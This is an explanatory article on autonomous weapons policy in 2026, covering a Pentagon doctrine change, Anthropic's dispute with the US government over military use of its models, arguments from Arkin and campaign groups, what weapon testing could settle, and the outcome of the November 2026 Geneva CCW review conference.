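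In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement can be consistent with the doctrine because it describes current practice, while the doctrine looks ahead.

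### Anthropic's dispute with the government

Fully autonomous weapons were also one source of a dispute in early 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic already supplied the military and accepted most uses of its models, but it refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced models weren't yet reliable enough to run such weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He didn't rule the weapons out permanently, and offered to help make the models more reliable.

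The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a private company shouldn't dictate how the armed forces work. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. However, the memorandum's text applies to a repeated pattern of conduct and allows temporary exceptions.

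The government has a point about control. A commander can't rely on a weapon whose supplier might switch it off during a battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country defends itself. But Anthropic's claim about reliability is a separate, factual one, which tests of a particular model in a particular weapon could support or refute. A supplier may know about weaknesses its customer hasn't found, so the military should want to hear the objection even if it keeps the final decision.

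### Existing law, new bans and machines that might spare civilians

The United States, Russia and Israel maintain that the existing laws of war are enough, according to a Reuters account in Al Bayan. On this view, it is already illegal to use a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever technology it contains, and lawyers can catch such a weapon in a review before anyone uses it. Relying on existing law also avoids the risk that a new treaty would accidentally ban useful defensive weapons or go out of date as the technology changes. But a legal review is only as good as the test results it relies on, and the government that wants the weapon usually conducts both the tests and the review in private.

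The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others if there were limits on their targets, the area they cover and how long they stay active, and an effective way to switch them off. A missile-defence gun could meet those conditions. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

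Others argue that refusing to use autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. The White House memorandum claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the argument more fully in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He reasoned that a frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could be fatal, while a robot can take the risk of waiting. He added that robots don't feel anger or want revenge, and may combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He was arguing for research into such machines and did not claim they already existed.

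His argument is worth taking seriously, because human soldiers do kill civilians out of fear, anger and confusion. But a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. An army that attacks 50 targets a week with a 10% error rate makes five mistakes. If a machine halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets a week, the army will make 50 mistakes. The Straits Times column on human control notes that AI can vastly increase the number of potential targets even when people make the final decisions.

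### What better test data could settle

Good data could settle a fair amount of this debate. Testers could give a weapon and trained soldiers the same images and time limit, then compare how often each mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. They could also measure whether the weapon stays inside its assigned area, whether it stops when ordered to, and how many planted errors its operators catch. If the weapon did much worse than soldiers, Arkin's argument wouldn't apply to it. If it did much better, campaigners would have to give up the claim that it is less accurate. The results would hold only for the conditions tested, so an enemy could make them out of date by changing tactics.

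Tests can help less with predictability, because the two sides may disagree about how much predictability is enough. Tests could show that a weapon attacks the wrong target in 1% of exercises, but someone still has to decide whether 1% is tolerable. Tests also cannot show how many more attacks a government would order once attacking became cheap and safe for its own soldiers.

Some people object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. They think a machine shouldn't decide to kill a human being, even if it never makes a mistake. One reply is that killing someone with an artillery shell doesn't respect their dignity either. But a person chooses where to fire the shell, and the objection is to handing that choice to a machine.

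Testing can only partly settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. If a weapon attacks a school bus for a reason nobody foresaw, the commander who launched it may have committed no crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to hold someone responsible anyway. Test records could still change individual cases. A commander who had read that the weapon mistook one bus in 20 for a troop carrier, and sent it into a town anyway, could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseen.

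### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a few can block proposals that most support.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules. Despite its heavy dependence on drones, Ukraine was among those that backed or were open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote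 that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty within a year.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia also objected to the agenda on the opening day, demanding that the European Union and other observers speak only in one session at the end of the week. Procedural disputes then prevented the conference from formally reviewing the treaty.

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. The text uses "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

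Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that it fell short of the Secretary-General's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The praise has some basis, since the major military powers have agreed to help write a text after years of discussing whether one was needed. However, the conference did not make any weapon illegal.

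If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can veto a decision. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots had already identified the Assembly as a possible forum. But a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and those with the most advanced autonomous weapons would be the least likely to join.
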